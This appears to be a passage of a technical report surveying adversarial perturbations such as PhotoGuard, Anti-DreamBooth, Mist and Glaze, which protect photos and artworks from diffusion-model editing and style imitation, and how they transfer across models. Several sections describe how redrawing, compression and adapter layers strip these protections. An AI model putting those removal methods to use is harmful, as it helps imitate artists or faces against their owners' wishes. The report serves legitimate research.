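Perturbations aimed at the denoiser are a harder test of transfer, because versions 1 and 2 have different denoisers. The table shows how far these perturbations lowered the prompt-match score in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, compared with edits of unaltered pictures.

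| Perturbation computed on | Drop on 1.4 | Drop on 1.5 | Drop on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| 1.5 | 4.81 | 4.85 | 3.55 |
| 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 4.05 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did 88% as much damage to version 2.1 as perturbations computed on 2.1 itself. Those computed on 2.1 did 16% as much damage to 1.5 as 1.5's own, little more than random noise did.

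The study concludes that version 2 inherited the flaws of version 1 and added new ones. This assumes that the developers built version 2 by training version 1 further, which the study states without evidence. Demontis and colleagues' formula suggests a different explanation. In its simplest form, the share of damage that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients. That angle is the same in both directions, so a difference as large as 88% against 16% points to their third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. The search on version 2.1 may have found changes that rely on peculiarities of that model, while the search on 1.5 found changes that also work on other models. This is only a hint, since the formula describes small changes in a model's loss and the study measured how well pictures match prompts.

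Other studies confirm the transfer from version 1 to version 2. Le and colleagues computed perturbations on version 1.4 and ran DreamBooth on 2.1. The detector found no face in 62% of the results and the similarity was 0.31, almost the same as when they used 2.1 itself as the surrogate. On version 2.0, the figures were 70% and 0.27. Using versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 together as surrogates improved them to 79% and 0.24, much as Liu and colleagues had found with several classifiers.

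Park and colleagues protected four photos of each of ten people, using version 1.5 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 12/255. They then fine-tuned three versions, including SDXL, on the same protected photos. Their score multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the average similarity of those faces to the real person, so lower scores mean better protection.

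| Protection | Fine-tuned on 1.5 | Fine-tuned on 2.1 | Fine-tuned on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder version) | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| Protective diffusion model | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

PhotoGuard lowered the score by 58% on both version 1.5 and version 2.1. PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and AdvDM had no protective effect on SDXL. The small increases above 0.662 are probably due to chance, because the test covered only ten people.

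Park and colleagues' own method, the protective diffusion model, is a network that, once trained, produces a perturbation for any new photo in about a second. It lowered the score by 83% on both 1.5 and 2.1, and by 30% on SDXL. Some of its effect evidently doesn't depend on the old encoder, but Park and colleagues had no random-noise control, so ordinary sensitivity to a noisy photo could account for part of the 30%.

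The failure on SDXL also doesn't prove that the new encoder is responsible, because SDXL's denoiser and text encoders are new as well, and the fine-tuning program enlarged the photos from 512 to 1,024 pixels before using them, which may have blurred the perturbations. Pairing SDXL's denoiser with the old encoder would be a cleaner test, but the denoiser has learned to work with the new encoder's latents. The results do show that these protections survive a new denoiser when the encoder stays the same, and that most of them fail when the encoder, the other components and the image size all change.

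### Encoder or denoiser

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* identifies the denoiser as the most vulnerable part of Stable Diffusion. The study perturbed images to disrupt one component's output at a time, then edited them with version 1.5. Attacks on the denoiser's convolutional layers lowered the prompt-match score from 34.74 to 29.89. Attacks on the encoder lowered it only to 33.82, close to the 34.18 for random noise.

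The prompt-match score is a poor measure of damage from an encoder attack, which can ruin a person's likeness while the edit still follows the prompt, as the wedding suits showed. Tang and colleagues found that PhotoGuard often made edits match their prompts better. But the choice of score doesn't fully explain the encoder attack's weak results. The study also compared edits of perturbed and unaltered pictures by PSNR, which is lower when the edits differ more. The encoder attack did no better than noise (15.6 against 15.5 decibels), while the denoiser attack lowered PSNR to 11.8.

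The encoder attack may have been weak because the study pushed the latent away from its original position in any direction and stopped after 15 rounds, whereas PhotoGuard moved the latent towards a chosen target for 200 rounds. Xue and colleagues, who ran 100 rounds and used a high-contrast target, got the opposite ranking. Their edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard's encoder version had an FID of 342, compared with 252 for AdvDM and 62 without protection. Even *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* found the encoder attack slightly better at lowering the prompt-match score when the edit replaced only part of a picture.

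Xue and colleagues then tried to separate the two components by skipping the encoder and altering the latent directly. They allowed changes nearly ten times their usual limit for pixels, but the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. They suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input makes it hard to fool, which is plausible because at most noise levels that noise would drown out a carefully chosen pattern. The same kind of search also failed on a generator without an encoder. Both results rest on example pictures.

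Their faster version of AdvDM provides numerical evidence. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's loss with respect to the picture is a product:

(the denoiser's error) × (how its prediction changes with the latent) × (how the latent changes with the picture)

Xue and colleagues left out the middle factor, the only one that describes how to make the denoiser's prediction less accurate. The search then took half the time and memory, and the FID of the edits was 243 instead of 252. Lowering the denoiser's error instead of raising it also disrupted edits, by blurring them. In a survey of 53 people, this version ranked above PhotoGuard and AdvDM for strength of protection. This suggests that confusing the denoiser is not what causes the damage, since making its task easier should then have helped the person editing the picture.

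Peng and colleagues tested whether the denoiser can learn from a distorted latent. They fine-tuned a model on a single picture until the model had memorised it, then checked how closely the model reproduced the picture's latent. It reproduced the distorted latents of protected pictures about as accurately as the latents of normal ones, so the denoiser had learned accurately from incorrect latents.

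These experiments are good evidence that the encoder amplifies small changes, but they don't show that an encoder objective gives the best protection. Every pixel perturbation passes through the encoder, so a search aimed at the denoiser also distorts the latent, and it can find a distortion that does more harm later in the model. This is why PhotoGuard's full version did more damage than its encoder version.

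Park and colleagues' method is the clearest example. Let r be the denoiser's error on the protected photo, meaning the predicted noise minus the true noise, and let s be its average error on one fixed target picture. Their objective is

maximise (r · s)/‖s‖

Park and colleagues' objective counts only the part of the error that points along s. If s points along the first axis, an error of (3, 4) counts as 3, whereas AdvDM would count its whole length, 5. In a test on faces, an untargeted search like AdvDM's raised the average length of the error from 40.5 to 57.4 but lowered the face score only from 0.406 to 0.346. Park and colleagues' objective raised the length less, to 52.1, but lowered the score to 0.069. Their explanation is that errors pointing the same way across several photos add up during fine-tuning and teach the model one consistent mistake, while errors in different directions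 do not.

Le and colleagues got the opposite result with a fixed target, which lowered the similarity in their test only slightly, from 0.63 without protection to 0.57. Their targeted search pulled the model's output towards its output for the target picture. Park and colleagues found that matching a target exactly also reduces the denoiser's error, which makes the photo easier to learn from. With a budget of 8/255, exact matching gave a face score of 0.457, worse than no protection.

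### What removes the protection

A perturbation that depends on precise alignment with the encoder's weights should be sensitive to anything that disturbs it. Anti-DreamBooth does not appear robust to JPEG compression in Le and colleagues' own results, although they describe it as reasonably robust to both compression and blurring. After compression, the detector failed to find a face in only 8% to 19% of portraits, down from 63%, and the similarity rose from 0.33 to between 0.49 and 0.59. Much of the remaining effect was lower picture quality.

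Park and colleagues found the same with portraits on version 1.5. JPEG compression raised PhotoGuard's face score from 0.172 to 0.408 and Anti-DreamBooth's from 0.308 to 0.399, close to the 0.420 of unprotected photos. Resizing, blurring and conversion to another file format had similar effects. Websites routinely make such changes to pictures, so a protection can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. The protective diffusion model held up better, with scores between 0.123 and 0.221, because its training had rewarded perturbations that survive compression, resizing and noise. But passing the photos through another image generator removed nearly all of its effect too.

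Someone who wants to use protected pictures can also change the model instead of the pictures. Peng and colleagues added small trainable layers to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only those layers to reconstruct protected photos correctly, which moved the distorted latents back towards where they should be. They then ran DreamBooth as usual. On one set of portraits, Mist had reduced a similar face score to 0.035. The score rose to 0.521 with added layers in the encoder alone and to 0.557 with layers in both halves, but only to 0.101 with layers in the decoder alone. This is further evidence that the protection works through the encoder.

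The other eight protections did no better. On the same portraits, all nine scored between 0.035 and 0.456 before the change and between 0.486 and 0.607 after it. Peng and colleagues don't give a score for unprotected photos, but Le and colleagues' figures for the same model and collection of portraits imply about 0.48, though for a different selection of people. The photos can therefore have kept little protection after the change.

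Salman and colleagues warned in 2023 that PhotoGuard might not work on future models. They proposed that developers train each new model to respond to existing perturbations as the old one did, so that photos already online would stay protected. Transfer would then depend on developers choosing to cooperate. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), no existing method for protecting photos works against closed commercial editors.

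## Diffusion models that work directly on pixels

A pixel-space diffusion model generates images as Stable Diffusion does, but without an encoder. If protective perturbations work mainly through the encoder, they should have little effect on such a model, even when they are optimized using that model's own weights. Xue and Chen compared the two kinds of model in 2024 and found a large difference in how much the perturbations affected them, though the models they used are now old.

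The tests covered three latent models and three pixel-space ones. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, whose denoiser is a transformer. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, which generate a 64-by-64-pixel image and then enlarge it to 256 by 256. The training data roughly matched across the two groups. DiT and Guided Diffusion were trained on ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF were trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned images.

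For each model, Xue and Chen perturbed images with PGD to raise that model's own denoising error, as AdvDM does, and then edited them with SDEdit. They used ImageNet photographs for the two ImageNet models and 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for the others. The table gives the FID of the edits, which rises as the edits get worse.

| Model | Works on | No perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
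|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The first stage of DeepFloyd IF has such a high FID even without perturbation that some damage might not show up in the score, but LPIPS shows the same pattern. At 16/255, the LPIPS distance between the edits and the original pictures rose from 0.20 to 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 0.14 to 0.15 for DeepFloyd's first stage. It rose by 0.05 and 0.06 for the other two pixel-space models, perhaps because their edits retained some of the perturbation.

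The surrogate and the target were always the same model, so this did not test transfer. That makes the result more discouraging for protection, because if a search with full access to a pixel-space model can't disrupt it, a perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion has little chance of doing so.

Perturbations disrupted both DiT, a latent model with a transformer, and latent models with U-Nets, so the type of denoiser didn't determine whether they worked. It may still affect how much damage they do. DiT's FID rose by 89 at the largest budget, about half as much as Stable Diffusion's. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) found that the protections it tested tended to be weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer, than on models with U-Nets. But Stable Diffusion 3 also has a new encoder, so the transformer may not be the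 reason.

### How training on noise makes a denoiser robust

Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models to their training on noisy pictures. The noise is often far stronger than any perturbation budget allows, so it masks a small perturbation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of a well-aimed perturbation add up while those of random noise mostly cancel. Training on noise must also change the weights, and a linear model shows how.

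Suppose a denoiser computes each colour value of the cleaned picture as a weighted sum of the noisy values, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Noise with a standard deviation of σ adds a random error to this sum. The error averages zero, but it raises the average squared error to

(error without noise)² + σ² (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Training therefore penalises large weights, and the penalty grows with the noise. The worst perturbation within a budget of ε shifts the same sum by

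ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

so smaller weights limit the damage from perturbations too.

The encoder in the earlier example summed 192 colour values with weights of +1 and −1. A denoiser couldn't use that rule, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, would typically move the sum by 0.5 × √192, or about 7, twice its normal variation of 3.5. In a smooth part of a picture, a better rule is to average the 192 values, giving each a weight of 1/192. Noise then typically moves the result by only 0.5/√192, or about 0.036. A perturbation that changes each value by up to 16/255 can move the average by at most the same amount, about 0.063, whereas in the encoder example the perturbation grew 14 times relative to normal variation.

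Real denoisers aren't linear, and they also train on pictures with very little noise, for which the penalty is weak. The argument also applies to Stable Diffusion's denoiser, because it trains on noisy latents, but the encoder amplifies the perturbation before it reaches the denoiser.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, bypassed the encoder by adapting Anti-DreamBooth's search to change the latents of portraits directly. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the altered latents. The portraits decoded from these latents had an odd change of style. The fine-tuned model generated portraits with much the same look and little further damage, so it had simply learned what the latents showed.

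Yang and colleagues offer only example pictures as evidence. They let each number in the latent change by at most 16/255, so their test shows that the denoiser withstands small changes to its input but does not show that it would withstand the much larger changes an encoder produces. In 2023, Xue and colleagues had allowed larger changes to the latent and reached a similar conclusion, also from examples.

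*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) kept the encoder but trained it to be more robust, and the resulting latent model withstood Mist's perturbations.

### What pixel-space models don't resist

Yang and colleagues also attacked a pixel-space model and tracked the perturbation through its U-Net. Averaged over 200 pictures, the difference between the features of perturbed and unaltered inputs was small in the first half of the network, grew in the second half, and shrank again before the output. They suggest that the U-Net's shortcuts, which carry information from early layers straight to late ones, dilute the disturbance. The internal features are therefore easier to disturb than the final prediction.

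Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited those features in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*. Their search pushes the features in the middle of the U-Net away from their original values instead of raising the denoising error. It also drops the limit on how much each colour value can change and uses a trained classifier's features to keep the picture looking similar. To make the changes look natural, it alters the picture's latent in a separate autoencoder and decodes the result.

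Shih and colleagues tested three small pixel-space models, which generate churches, cats and faces, on 30 pictures each. Their perturbations spoiled the edits where the usual searches failed. Those computed on the church model were only slightly less effective against a model that generates bedrooms. The researchers conclude that pixel-space models resist changes to individual pixels but not changes to what the picture looks like. The perturbations lowered the quality of the protected pictures, which the researchers say does not yet match what protections achieve against latent models.

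These pixel-space models are all older designs than Just Image Transformers (JiT), which Li and He introduced in 2025. *Trajectory Consistency for One-Step Generation on Euler Mean Flows* (2026) describes JiT as a plain transformer that processes 16-by-16-pixel patches with no latent encoding. Its weights are public, and *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) builds on them. Other recent generators, such as the one in *RAE-AR* (2026), replace Stable Diffusion's kind of encoder with one trained to represent image content, such as DINOv2.

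There appears to be no published test of protective perturbations on either kind of generator as of December 2026. The closest work is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026), which studies encoders that turn pictures into discrete codes but doesn't test protections. If the argument about noise holds, JiT should resist small perturbations. Generators built on DINOv2 are harder to predict, because they have an encoder that someone could attack, but existing protections target a different one.

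### When failed transfer removes the protection

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that generators, unlike classifiers, produce a new picture. A generator that the perturbation doesn't affect can therefore redraw the protected picture without the perturbation. Anyone can then use the copy with any model, including the one the owner chose as the surrogate. When a perturbation fails to fool a second classifier, the picture is unchanged and the perturbation still works on the first classifier.

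Xue and Chen demonstrated this with DeepFloyd IF. AdvDM's protection, at a budget of 16/255, raised the FID of edits from 166 to 297. After DeepFloyd IF redrew the protected pictures, the FID fell to 161, slightly better than without protection. Redrawing them with a latent model instead gave an FID of 300. For pictures protected by PhotoGuard, redrawing with the latent model made the edits worse, raising the FID from 375 to 385. Xue and Chen attribute this to perturbations transferring well between latent models, so that they disrupt the redrawing model too.

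A redrawing model can also work on latents instead of pixels. Zhao and colleagues used FLUX.1, a latent model whose denoiser is a transformer and whose encoder differs from Stable Diffusion's. They protected pictures with six methods at a budget of 16/255, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate. Four were PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, and a faster version of AdvDM by Xue and colleagues. The other two, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, are designed against inpainting, in which an editor replaces part of a picture.

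The test consisted of 2,100 inpainting tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared each edit with the same edit of the unprotected original, so a high PSNR and a low FID mean that little protection is left. These are the results for edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Protection | PSNR, protected | PSNR, redrawn | FID, protected | FID, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 18.5 | 60 | 25 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 19.4 | 79 | 21 |
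| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 19.3 | 53 | 20 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 17.9 | 72 | 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 17.5 | 70 | 34 |
| Faster AdvDM | 16.0 | 19.1 | 43 | 22 |
| None | – | 19.6 | – | 19 |

Redrawing raised PSNR by about 3 to 6 decibels and lowered FID by roughly 50% to 70%. The last row is the best reference point because redrawing changes even an unprotected picture. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard came within 0.3 decibels of that row, so they kept almost none of their protection, while Mist and PhotoGuard kept a little. At a budget of 8/255, all six protections came within 0.2 decibels of it. Zhao and colleagues also used random noise, which may account for part of the effect.

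Zhao and colleagues report that FLUX.1 did better than an older redrawing method, and attribute this partly to the older method using the same family of models as the editors. Xue and Chen, however, describe that method as using Guided Diffusion, a pixel-space model. In Zhao and colleagues' results, pictures redrawn by the older method had a PSNR between 16.1 and 16.6 with any of the six protections and 16.6 without protection. The pixel-space model had therefore removed nearly all the protection too, which suggests that its scores were low because it had lost more of the picture's detail.

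A model of any architecture can remove a perturbation that doesn't transfer to it, even if it has the same kind of denoiser as the model the perturbation was computed on. Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on Step1X-Edit, an editor with a transformer denoiser, and the perturbations disrupted it. Redrawing the perturbed images with FLUX.1, which also uses a transformer, cut the FID of Step1X-Edit's edits by more than half for all three methods.

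The redrawn copies could also be used for fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues ran DreamBooth on pictures protected by PhotoGuard, a classifier recognised the intended subject in 24% of the generated pictures. The figure was 61% with redrawn copies and 59% with pictures that had never been protected.

Some people won't need a separate redrawing step. Zhao and colleagues gave pictures protected on Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures. They show examples but give no scores.

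### Protections designed to resist redrawing

Many protections come with evidence of robustness, but often only against simpler processing than redrawing by a diffusion model. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), for instance, reports tests with added noise, blurring, JPEG compression, resizing and super-resolution. A protection can survive such changes and still be weakened by redrawing. WaveGuard, a protection from *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026), still worked clearly better than no protection after JPEG compression and blurring, but redrawing by a diffusion model brought its scores much closer to those of unprotected pictures.

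*StyleGuard* (2025) searches for perturbations that also resist purification, and reports that they still disrupt the imitation of an artist's style after purification. Shih and colleagues' perturbations might in principle survive redrawing by the pixel-space models they disrupt, but they were tested only against JPEG compression and against cropping followed by resizing.

Yang and colleagues found it impractical to include the redrawing in the search for a perturbation that still works on the redrawn picture. Computing gradients through just five denoising steps took up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Redrawing is also random. When they redrew a clean picture and its perturbed version 100 times each, the results varied far more than the two inputs had differed, and the two sets of results largely overlapped, so no perturbation can reliably control details that fine.

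Their method, AntiPure, therefore tries to make the redrawing model produce a bad copy by raising its denoising error. It also tries to increase the fine detail in the model's estimate of the clean picture, because a diffusion model controls fine detail less tightly than overall structure. Finally, it tries to make the model's predictions for different noise levels more alike, so that the model removes noise less appropriately at each step.

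They compared AntiPure with AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and a variant of Anti-DreamBooth on two sets of 50 people. The perturbation limit was equivalent to 8/255 as defined in this report. After a pixel-space model redrew the protected photos, they ran DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. On one set of portraits, the similarity was 0.61 with AntiPure and 0.64 to 0.67 with the other methods. On the second set, it was 0.55 with AntiPure and 0.59 to 0.61 with the others.

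These gains are modest. Photos that were neither protected nor redrawn gave a similarity of 0.69 on the first set, so most of the person's likeness survived. Some of the drop may also come from the redrawing itself, since Yang and colleagues give no score for unprotected photos after redrawing. AntiPure had a larger effect on visible quality, leaving speckles and patches of strange texture on the generated faces. The researchers consider these flaws enough for people to recognise the pictures as fake. They say distorting a person's identity after thorough redrawing isn't feasible.

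AntiPure also needs the weights of the redrawing model. The owner of a photo therefore has to guess which model a stranger will use to redraw it, as well as which model the stranger will edit or fine-tune with. Yang and colleagues leave better transfer between redrawing models to future work.

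## Glaze and the protection of an artist's style

Glaze is a free program that cloaks artworks against imitation. The University of Chicago laboratory that made it had earlier released *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), a cloak intended to let people post photos of themselves without strangers' software learning to recognise them.

A face recogniser turns each photo into a list of features and gives a new photo the name stored with the most similar features. Fawkes is a form of data poisoning that slightly alters a user's photos so that their features resemble someone else's. A company that collects these photos stores the wrong features under the user's name, so its recogniser fails to identify the user in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera.

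Suppose a recogniser uses only two features. Alice's real face has the features (4, 0), her cloaked photos have (0, 4), and another person, Beth, has (3, 1). A new, uncloaked photo of Alice is 5.7 away from her cloaked photos but only 1.4 away from Beth's, so the recogniser identifies her as Beth. The cloak works only if someone like Beth is in the system. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, the protection rate was 68% when the system included two people and above 99% when it included more than six.

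### Cloaks on commercial face recognition

Cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate moved a photo's features much less on a different recogniser than on the surrogate itself. Shan and colleagues therefore gave their surrogates some adversarial training, which Springer and colleagues later found to improve transfer between classifiers. The protection rate was then between 95% and 100% for every pairing of four surrogates with four target models.

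They also tried three commercial services, uploading 50 cloaked photos of one of the researchers and then testing each service on 32 uncloaked ones. When the uploaded photos were also uncloaked, the services recognised the researcher every time. The table shows how often they failed when the uploaded photos were cloaked.

| Service | Cloaks from an ordinary surrogate | Cloaks from an adversarially trained surrogate |
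|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The difference between the columns is good evidence that the choice of surrogate matters, but a test with one person's face can't establish a general protection rate. Shan and colleagues expected cloaks to keep up as the services improved, but conceded that a future workaround could expose photos people had already cloaked.

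### A published photo can't be updated

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that cloaks can't keep up with new recognisers. Once a company has copied a photo, the owner can't change the cloak on that copy, but the company can replace its recogniser whenever it likes. The cloak therefore has to work on every recogniser that anyone builds for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. Even a company that knows nothing about cloaks can defeat them by keeping the photos and adopting a better model later.

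For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all the stored photos of that person and measured how often various recognisers misidentified the person's ordinary photos. The first public version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the recogniser used as its surrogate. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect transfer in the original study, although the two studies used different people, recognisers and ways of matching photos.

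Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, used a newer face recogniser as its surrogate. It misled that recogniser every time and transferred to several others, but it failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. MagFace had come out in March 2021 and CLIP in January, so a company could have defeated this version of Fawkes without waiting for newer models. The evidence that transfer fades with time comes from ordinary photographs. Perturbations computed jointly on four ImageNet classifiers from around 2015 worked well on other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

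Updating the cloak doesn't restore protection if photos with the old cloak remain in use. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the recogniser that version 1.0 had always misled was wrong only 6% of the time. The two-feature example shows why. A photo whose cloak has failed still has features close to (4, 0), so a new photo of Alice is nearer to it than to any photo of Beth. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that even one unprotected photo could greatly reduce a person's protection. In Shan and colleagues' own test, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos were uncloaked.

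### How Glaze separates style from content

According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Kim Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself, then emailed its creators to ask whether it could also protect her art.

By 2023, anyone could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on about 20 of an artist's works and generate new pictures in the same style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) adapted Fawkes, a tool designed to block face recognition, and found that it offered little protection against this; artists rated it successful only 41% of the time. A face recogniser's features mostly represent identity, but those of an image generator's encoder represent objects, positions and colours as well as style. When a cloak shifts a painting's features towards those of an unrelated painting, much of the shift therefore has little to do with style.

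Glaze avoids this in three steps:

1. It chooses a distant style. The program averages the features of the artist's works and compares the result with the averages for a large set of other styles, 1,119 in the study. It then picks one at random from those that are farther away than half of the set but not among the farthest quarter.
2. It makes a restyled copy of the artwork. Stable Diffusion redraws the work in the chosen style, for instance as an oil painting by Van Gogh, and keeps the subject and composition much the same.
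3. It searches for a perturbation that moves the features of the original towards those of the copy.

If x is the artwork, c the restyled copy and E the encoder, the search in the third step is

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(c)‖² + α · max( LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0 )

Glaze limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two pictures, instead of the usual limit on the change to each colour value. The second term is zero while the LPIPS is below the limit p, and then grows with the excess. With p = 0.05, a perturbation with an LPIPS of 0.04 adds no penalty, while one with 0.07 adds 0.02 × α. The artist publishes x + δ and no longer needs the copy.

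PhotoGuard's encoder version also moves a picture's features towards a target, but it can use the same grey picture for every photo. Glaze's target is a restyled copy with nearly the same content as the original, so most of the difference between them is style. Suppose one feature measured content and another measured style. An unrelated painting might differ from the original by 4 in content and 3 in style, a distance of 5. If a perturbation can move the features by 2, moving them towards that painting changes the style by only 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. Moving them towards a copy that differs by 3 in style and not at all in content changes the style by the full 2. Real features don't separate so neatly, and Shan and colleagues say that nobody can define style mathematically, but using the copy as a target means they don't have to.

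They also argued that style imitation is easier to disrupt than face recognition. A recogniser's output stays the same until the features shift enough for another name to match better. A generator's output changes continuously, so even a small shift in the features makes the imitation a blend of two styles, which may be useless to someone who wants to pass it off as the artist's work.

### What artists thought of it

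Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 members of the art community, most of them professional artists. Of these, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Among those who posted work online, 53% had already removed some of it or begun posting less, or expected to. More than 92% said they would post cloaked work on their own websites at a perturbation limit of 0.05. About a third would accept a limit of 0.2, at which the cloak is plainly visible.

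To measure protection, Shan and colleagues showed artists four original works next to four imitations and asked how successful the protection had been. The table gives the share who answered "successful" or "very successful".

| Test | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, living artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| Mimic's encoder differs from the artist's | – | over 90.2% |
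| Commercial imitation service, living artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| Commercial imitation service, historical artists | 7.2% | 92.1% |
| Only a quarter of the works cloaked | – | 87.2% |

In the test with different encoders, the mimic's encoder was trained on ImageNet. The artist's surrogate had a different design and was trained on either ImageNet or a collection of faces. Protection was slightly better when both were trained on ImageNet. Shan and colleagues interpreted the result as an example of the well-known transfer between large models. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that three other protections had no effect on SDXL, whose encoder also differs from their surrogate. But the two studies measured protection differently. In Shan and colleagues' test, artists could count an imitation as a failure just because it looked bad, even if it was in the right style, and there was no random-noise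 comparison to show how much of the damage came from transfer.

The commercial service, scenario.gg, didn't disclose its model. Shan and colleagues noted that most mimics used Stable Diffusion. If the service did too, its encoder may have matched Glaze's surrogate, in which case the test would be weak evidence of transfer.

They also reported that protection stayed above 85% when a mimic tried to remove the cloak by compressing the pictures, adding noise to them or repairing the results. But they told users that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that later methods might expose works already cloaked. By June 2023, three months after its release, people had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times.

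### Imitations of protected and unprotected art, side by side

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) considered a more resourceful imitator in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. In their threat model, the artist cloaks every picture online, which most artists can't manage. The imitator can process those pictures in any way and choose how to fine-tune the generator.

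They cloaked 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at full strength. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cloaked works and, for comparison, on the originals. Five raters saw each pair of imitations and chose the one that better matched the artist's style. In a separate study, raters chose the higher-quality imitation. Raters should prefer the imitation of protected art 50% of the time if a protection has no effect, and close to 0% if it works perfectly.

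| Protection | Style, unprocessed | Style, processed | Quality, unprocessed | Quality, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 30.8% | 41.6% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| Mist | 19.4% | 44.2% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8% | 44.0% | 11.6% | 45.0% |

The "processed" columns show the results for the most effective of four methods of processing the pictures before or during imitation. This method uses a generator to redraw much of the fine detail. The other three also weakened most of the protections. The methods rely mainly on freely available tools, several of which are older than the protections.

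Even after the best processing, raters preferred the imitations of unprotected art somewhat more often. That advantage disappeared when Hönig and colleagues let the forger pick the best of four results for each prompt. Raters then preferred the imitations of cloaked art between 51% and 62% of the time. A real forger would also choose among several attempts, but the model trained on unprotected art had only one, so a figure above 50% doesn't mean that cloaked art is better training material.

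Glaze gave the weakest protection of the three even before any processing. In the original study, raters judged imitations of protected art successful about 6% of the time and imitations of unprotected art unsuccessful about 4% of the time. Raters should prefer an imitation of protected art only if it succeeds or the imitation of unprotected art fails, so Hönig and colleagues calculated that they should have preferred the imitation of Glazed art at most 10% of the time. The measured rates were two to three times as high.

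The likely reason is the fine-tuning setup. Glaze worked when Hönig and colleagues used the fine-tuning program that Glaze's developers had shared with them, but it protected much less well against a standard public program that was not designed to defeat cloaks. The two programs differed in their software library, settings and model. The developers' program apparently used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper names version 2.1.

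Those two versions have the same encoder, so a difference between encoders can't explain the weaker protection. The cloak presumably distorted the latents just as much, but what the denoiser learned from them depended on how it was trained. The evidence for this comparison is a set of example pictures based on one artist's work. The public program also produced better imitations of unprotected art, so some of Glaze's earlier success may have been due to a program that imitated art poorly.

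The raters were paid online workers. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of protective tools. The results varied widely between artists. After the best processing, raters preferred the quality of imitations of Glazed art 12% of the time for one artist and 56% for two others. Contemporary artists were no better protected on average than historical ones, even though the generator had seen little of their work before.

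Artists cannot easily tell which end of that range applies to them. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) aims to predict this for individual artworks. Its experiments cover 300 works, each cloaked with 54 protection recipes and then used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### The developers' reply and version 2.1

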